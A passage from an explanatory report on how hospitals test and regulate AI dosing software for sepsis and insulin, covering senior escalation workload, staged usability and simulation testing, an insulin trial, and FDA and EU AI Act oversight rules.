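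Separate screens would also make teamwork harder. In the sepsis case, the junior and the senior have to discuss the same patient by phone at night. If the junior reads from a detailed page while the senior sees a short suggestion with different facts, they may not notice the difference.

Testing would also become much harder. The London simulation needed 38 physicians to estimate, to within about eight percentage points, how often physicians stop unsafe advice. Two ranks, three levels of workload and four forms of help make 24 combinations to test. Estimating the rate as precisely for each combination, with different physicians each time, would take 912 intensive-care physicians. If the system kept learning, the results could be out of date before the study ended.

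On this evidence, the software should adapt to the case and let users choose how much detail to open. A hazardous dose, an unfamiliar patient or a poor response to treatment should change what every user sees for that patient.

### Who answers the junior's call?

After the London simulation, Festor and colleagues suggested that juniors might need to use some of these tools only with access to senior advice. Juniors in the simulation stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations when requests for another opinion were included, compared with 79% without them. That protection depends on a senior having time to answer.

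Suppose one senior covers two juniors overnight. Each junior has 12 patients and receives a recommendation for each of them every four hours, which makes 72 recommendations in a 12-hour shift. If the juniors call as often as juniors in the simulation wanted another opinion (70% of cases) and each call takes five minutes, the senior receives 50 calls and spends more than four hours answering them. The share of the shift taken up by calls is

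ρ = n × t / T

where n is the number of calls, t the minutes per call and T the minutes in the shift. Here ρ is 50 × 5/720, or about 35%. If calls arrive at random, a junior has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding the senior already busy with another call, before counting the senior's own patients.

The benefit per call would be small. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, about 1.4 of the 72 each night are. Referrals would catch an extra 15% of those, or about one every five nights, and this would take some 230 calls. This comparison understates the value of the calls, because many would also improve care in other ways. But it also assumes that the senior answers every call correctly, which is optimistic by the fortieth call of the night.

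Some of these calls might happen even without the software. Physicians in the simulation wanted another opinion 40% of the time before seeing any advice. That is close to the rate expected after they see it if 2% of recommendations were unsafe, about 36%. Asking also had no consequences for them, whereas a junior on a real ward may hesitate to wake a senior. A one-step button would make calling easier, so a hospital should plan for more calls than it has now.

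The table compares four arrangements for the same night. The two-minute calls and the 20% rate are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Calls | Senior's time | Share of shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senior approves every recommendation | 72 | 6 hours | 50% | Approval becomes a formality |
| Juniors call whenever they want | 50 | 4.2 hours | 35% | The senior is often busy |
| The same calls, with a prepared summary (two minutes each) | 50 | 1.7 hours | 14% | The senior may miss what the summary leaves out |
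| Calls for set triggers or a junior's own concern (20% of recommendations) | 14 | 1.2 hours | 10% | Juniors may see no trigger as a reason not to call |

Having the senior approve every recommendation may be less safe than it looks. The senior would have to make 72 quick decisions about patients they have not examined, which could introduce automation bias at the review stage too.

Triggers save more time, but they have to be well chosen. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) describes software for gynaecological cancer that brings in human experts when the model's uncertainty is high. The paper presents this as a design principle, not a tested way to reduce calls. Uncertainty would not have triggered a call for the bleeding man, because his record looked familiar. A second increase in noradrenaline within a few hours would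 have been a useful trigger for him, whatever the software recommended.

A hospital could combine triggers with prepared summaries, which would reduce the senior's time to about half an hour. A junior's concern should always be enough reason to call the senior, since it may be the only sign of a problem missing from the data. The hospital could also send some questions to a pharmacist or another doctor on the unit first, but this helps only if those colleagues have time. Saving questions for a fixed hour would work for a fluid balance review but not for a falling blood pressure.

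The hospital also has to decide what the software should do when no senior can answer. If it switches off completely, the junior loses it when help is scarcest. That protects patients only if unsupervised juniors make better decisions without the software. The London simulation's results don't show whether they do, because the team did not judge whether the juniors' unaided doses were safe. Until someone has compared decisions made with and without the software, a cautious option is to hide only the recommended dose and keep showing the measurements, the age of each result and the dose limits.

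## How should safe use be tested, and what do regulators require?

The shared screen and the rules for calling a senior depend on assumptions about how doctors will behave. A hospital can test these assumptions in stages, starting with tests in which mistakes cannot affect patients. Zhao describes the evidence for a learned policy as a ladder that begins with defining the clinical problem and ends with monitoring after launch. The tests that involve users or their patients form seven stages on this ladder.

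| Stage | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of recommendations | Doses that specialists find unreasonable | How a novice or tired doctor responds to them |
| Usability tests with each user group | Common misreadings, wrong units, missed notices | Rare use errors, effects on patients |
| Simulation with planted errors | How often doctors accept wrong advice and reject right advice | Habits that form over months of mostly correct advice |
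| Silent running on live data, with the advice hidden | Late or missing data, hazardous doses, the number of interruptions to expect | Anything that depends on a doctor seeing the advice |
| Small supervised deployment | Problems with ward rounds, handovers and orders | Rare harm, or whether patients do better than under usual care |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on patients | Rare harm, or which part of the system caused the effect |
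| Monitoring | Changes in the patients, the software and how doctors use it | What would have happened without the software |

Developers should fix some problems before any of these tests, such as recommendations for doses that clinicians would never accept. Zhao argues that a large penalty in the reward is not enough to rule out such doses, because gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty during learning. The retrained AI Clinician, for example, still recommended some hazardous doses despite its penalty.

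### Scoring doses against specialists' uncertainty

Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, piloted a form of expert review. Three intensive-care consultants read the records of ten past patients and entered the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give, along with how uncertain they were. The team turned each answer into a bell curve, centred on the preferred dose and wider for a less certain consultant. They then checked where the software's dose fell on each curve. Their C-score is the share of consultants who would find a dose a acceptable:

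C(a) = (1/N) Σ_i c_i(a)

Here N is the number of consultants, and c_i(a) is 1 if the dose is within consultant i's range of uncertainty and 0 otherwise. A stricter measure, the P-score, also decreases as a dose within a consultant's range moves away from that consultant's preferred dose. The "zero count" is the share of decisions in which the dose was outside every consultant's range.

| Source of the vasopressor dose | C-score | Zero count |
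|---|---|---|
| Treatment the patient received | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| AI Clinician's model | 0.47 | 23.3% |
| The team's newer policy | 0.64 | 3.3% |

The percentages fit a total of 30 decisions. If there were 30, no consultant would have accepted the AI Clinician's vasopressor dose in seven of them, compared with one for the newer policy. For fluid, both policies had slightly higher C-scores than the treatment patients received. Three consultants from one hospital trust are too few to show which policy is safer, and Li and colleagues called the exercise a small pilot.

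A dose outside every range could be dangerous, could be better than anything the consultants thought of, or could reflect something missing from the record. The fluid that patients actually received fell outside all three ranges in 13.3% of decisions, and the team suggests that such cases may involve events the data do not show. Reviewers should therefore discuss these doses one by one. A developer who only maximised the C-score would get a policy that copies specialists and cannot improve on them.

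### How many testers are enough?

In a usability test, people from the intended user groups carry out realistic tasks while observers note what goes wrong. If a share p of users would make a certain use error, the chance that at least one of n testers makes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group in the final test of a device. With 15 participants, the chance of seeing an error at least once is about 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵) if 10% of users make it, but only about 26% if 2% do. A 95% chance would require 29 participants for the 10% error and 149 for the 2% error. A test without errors is weak reassurance, because even if 18% of users would make an error, there is a 5% chance that none of 15 participants does.

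Each group needs the full number of testers. Suppose 10% of juniors misread the dose units and no seniors do. A mixed panel of five juniors and ten seniors has only a 41% chance of revealing the problem. Each group also has to be tested under busy conditions, since 15 rested testers in a quiet room cannot reveal an error that occurs only when the telephone keeps ringing. Testing 15 juniors and 15 seniors, each under both quiet and busy conditions, would take 30 doctors.

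Usability tests this small are useful because their main purpose is to find out why errors happen. If one tester confuses the pump's units, the manufacturer can correct the screen without knowing how common the mistake is.

Comparing two interfaces takes many more observations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

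planted errors, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that doctors accept with each version. If a new screen lowers that share from 20% to 10%, n is 196. The London simulation, a good model for this stage, had 76 unsafe recommendations. With two planted errors per doctor, a comparison would need about 100 doctors for each version, and somewhat more if some doctors are consistently more trusting than others.

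Silent running is better at finding rare faults. Software that makes one recommendation per bed every four hours produces 3,600 recommendations in 30 days in a 20-bed unit. If a fault affects one recommendation in 1,000, independently each time, it has a 97% chance of appearing at least once. Silent running would also reveal whether the software depends on laboratory results that arrive too late, as the AI Clinician's training data did. But patients still receive the doses their doctors choose, so each recommendation is based on a condition that resulted from usual care. A silent month therefore cannot show what condition patients would be in after a whole night on the software's recommended doses.

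### What to measure

Four measures apply from the simulation stage onwards.

| Measure | What to record | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Right and wrong advice separately | Mistaking a high acceptance rate for safe use |
| Time to decide | Time from opening the case to placing the order, with and without advice | Counting a skipped check as efficiency |
| Escalations | Who called, whether anyone answered, and whether the order changed | Counting an unanswered call as a caught error |
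| Overrides | The reason, the dose given instead, and what happened to the patient | Treating every override as a failure, or as a success |

Test reports should break down each measure by physicians' experience and workload. Suppose a simulation includes 90 wrong recommendations in quiet periods and 10 in busy ones. Doctors accept nine of the 90 (10%) and five of the 10 (50%), so the overall rate is 14%. If half of the wrong recommendations on a real ward come at busy times, doctors would accept 30% of them, more than twice the simulation's overall rate.

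On a ward, no one knows in advance which advice is wrong. A panel can review overrides afterwards, but it should also review a random sample of accepted recommendations. Otherwise the hospital would miss wrong advice that doctors accepted. The panel should judge each decision on what the doctor could have known at the time, not on the patient's outcome alone.

Zhao recommends that monitoring also track how often the software recommends each action, results for different patient groups, and changes in data quality. Significant changes should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version, or a new prospective study. Zhao also wants studies to report whether recommendations affect future training data. If doctors accept most of a policy's doses, the new records will mostly contain those doses, and a policy trained on them may learn its own earlier advice as if it were what clinicians prefer.

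DECIDE-AI, a guideline first published in May 2022, sets out what researchers should report when they first test such software in live care. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. It covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two related guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the skills users need and analyse errors. These guidelines make weaknesses easier to see, but a well-reported system can still be unsafe. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* also describes the stage DECIDE-AI covers, "early live clinical evaluation", as less clearly defined than the phases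 of drug trials.

### Insulin dosing reaches patients

Learned policies for insulin have gone through several of these stages. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. They first built a model that predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to insulin. They then trained a policy using that model, and also trained it to imitate clinicians so that its doses stayed within a reasonable range.

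The team compared the software with 15 physicians on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients, judging both against the doses an expert panel had agreed on.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel's dose (units of insulin) |
|---|---|
| Senior physicians (8–20 years of experience) | 0.95 |
| Software | 1.18 |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
| Junior physicians (1–3 years) | 1.46 |

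The software's doses were closer to the panel's than the junior physicians' were, but its lead over the intermediate group was no larger than the uncertainty Wang and colleagues report for its own score (±0.09). An average can also hide dangerous mistakes. Ten doses that are each wrong by one unit have the same average error as nine perfect doses and one that is wrong by ten units, which could cause a severe drop in blood glucose. The study tested the software and physicians separately, so it does not show whether junior physicians using the software would choose better doses or notice its worst recommendations.

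Next, endocrinologists (specialists in hormones and diabetes) used the system at the bedside for 20 patients. They reviewed its plans twice, at least two weeks apart, and adopted more of them the second time (77.5%). The team interprets the increase as growing trust. But the study included no planted errors, so the increase could mean that physicians had learned when the system was right or had begun to check it less.

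In the final stage, 16 patients received insulin under the system's guidance for five days, and physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. But the trial had no comparison group, and hospital patients often improve with regular meals and daily dose adjustments. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could also be as high as about 17%.

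A randomised trial of what appears to be the same system's successor provides much stronger evidence. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin doses from either the software or senior physicians with more than ten years of experience in endocrinology. In the software group, physicians reviewed and confirmed the doses on their morning rounds. Patients' glucose was within the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the senior physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The interval excluded a disadvantage of more than six points for the software, which met the standard the team had set in advance for counting it as no worse than the physicians.

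The result is good news for hospitals with few specialists, but the trial mainly tested the software's doses. Physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%), which was appropriate if nearly all the doses were good. Eight rejections are too few to show how well the physicians would catch a dangerous dose. Ying and colleagues also excluded patients with acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or surgery during their stay. Physicians would probably need to override the software more often in such patients.

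Insulin is also an easier case than sepsis. Each recommendation covered the next 24 hours, and glucose readings before meals and at bedtime showed whether the dose was working. A junior doctor adjusting a vasopressor at night has less time, and the patient's blood pressure can rise even when the treatment is wrong.

The trial's success does not extend to every product with a similar name. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews randomised trials of methods ranging from decision support to automated insulin delivery, and warns against treating "AI-assisted" as a single technology. Other learned policies are at a much earlier stage. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes a policy, learned from patient records, for treating a common stomach infection. Its developers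 stress that no one should use it to treat patients yet.

Live testing is uncommon for other kinds of decision support too. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found live or prospective evaluation in eight of 20 studies, and inconsistent usability testing. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review, found only six eligible studies among 5,987 citations.

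### When FDA regulates treatment advice

US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of a set of criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption (Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript). The right-hand column is an interpretation of how the criteria apply to a sepsis dosing policy, not an FDA ruling.

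| Criterion | Sepsis dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Fails if it analyses continuous blood pressure readings |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Probably meets it if it uses only separate readings and test results |
| Supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing judgement | Doubtful if it gives one exact dose when several are reasonable |
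| Lets the clinician independently review the basis of the advice | Fails if the decision is time-critical |

If software fails a criterion, FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, so the manufacturer has to meet the requirements for devices, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

FDA excludes time-critical decisions from the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot properly consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not defined "time-critical". In the examples in Innolitics' transcript, software that interprets a patient's daily blood tests and offers several options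 for intravenous fluid can qualify for the exemption, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Software that recommends a vasopressor dose for a patient in shock is almost certainly a device too.

The criterion on judgement may also influence design. FDA says software meets it by offering options, but not by giving a specific treatment directive. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but in sepsis several doses are usually reasonable. A manufacturer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to show several options. But in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians made better decisions in complex sepsis cases with a single recommendation than with two or three options. The legal category of an interface is therefore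 a poor guide to how safely physicians will use it.

### Device standards and the EU AI Act

IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for designing and testing medical device interfaces. The manufacturer describes the intended users and surroundings, identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm, and tests early versions to find problems. It then runs a final evaluation to check whether people can use the finished interface safely. In its 2016 guidance, FDA recommends similar steps, with the final test run under realistic conditions. For a dosing system that junior physicians will use at night, those conditions should include a night shift with interruptions.

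The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, expects many medical systems to fall into this category, particularly those the EU regulates as medical device software. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

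These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date appears to apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues knew the software's warnings were sometimes wrong but still missed most of the dangerous medicines it failed to flag. Ankolekar argues that a doctor who has already deferred to the software may explain a decision to the patient by simply repeating the software's conclusion, so having a human in charge does not guarantee a meaningful review.

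Human oversight can weaken a patient's legal position. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions "based solely on automated processing". Most clinical AI is not covered because a clinician formally makes the decision. If the clinician only clicks "accept", the patient may have neither an independent medical judgement nor the right to that information.

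### Can the clinician really review the advice?

FDA's exemption depends on what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for kidney failure based on practice guidelines, and the intended user has "sufficient time and training" to understand those guidelines. A junior doctor covering the ward at night may have neither, though a specialist in a clinic may well have both when using the same software for the same patient. Saleem and colleagues cite a study of 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found the output of such systems harder to interpret.

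A learned policy is harder for a doctor to review than a guideline. A doctor can look up a guideline and compare it with the patient, but cannot recalculate the policy's action values. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the method, the data, the validation results and any missing information about the patient. This description can help a doctor decide whether the software suits the patient, but it does not show whether a particular dose is right.

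Time is also a problem when the decision is not urgent. FDA's limit applies to the kind of decision, regardless of how busy the doctor is. A 300-word description of the advice's basis would take 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, but the senior with ten minutes for 12 patients has only 50 seconds for each. An overloaded doctor may therefore lack the time to review advice that formally meets the exemption's criteria. To avoid overload, FDA recommends showing the most important information first, as the shared screen does.

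FDA also says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice. That test should be routine for software that novice or overloaded doctors will use. Developers could plant an error in the stated basis, such as a weight from another patient's record, and give each doctor only as much time as they would have on the ward. The share of doctors who find the error would show whether independent review is realistic for them. If most juniors find it in five minutes but few busy seniors find it in 50 seconds, developers could move the patient's weight next to the dose and repeat the test with both groups.
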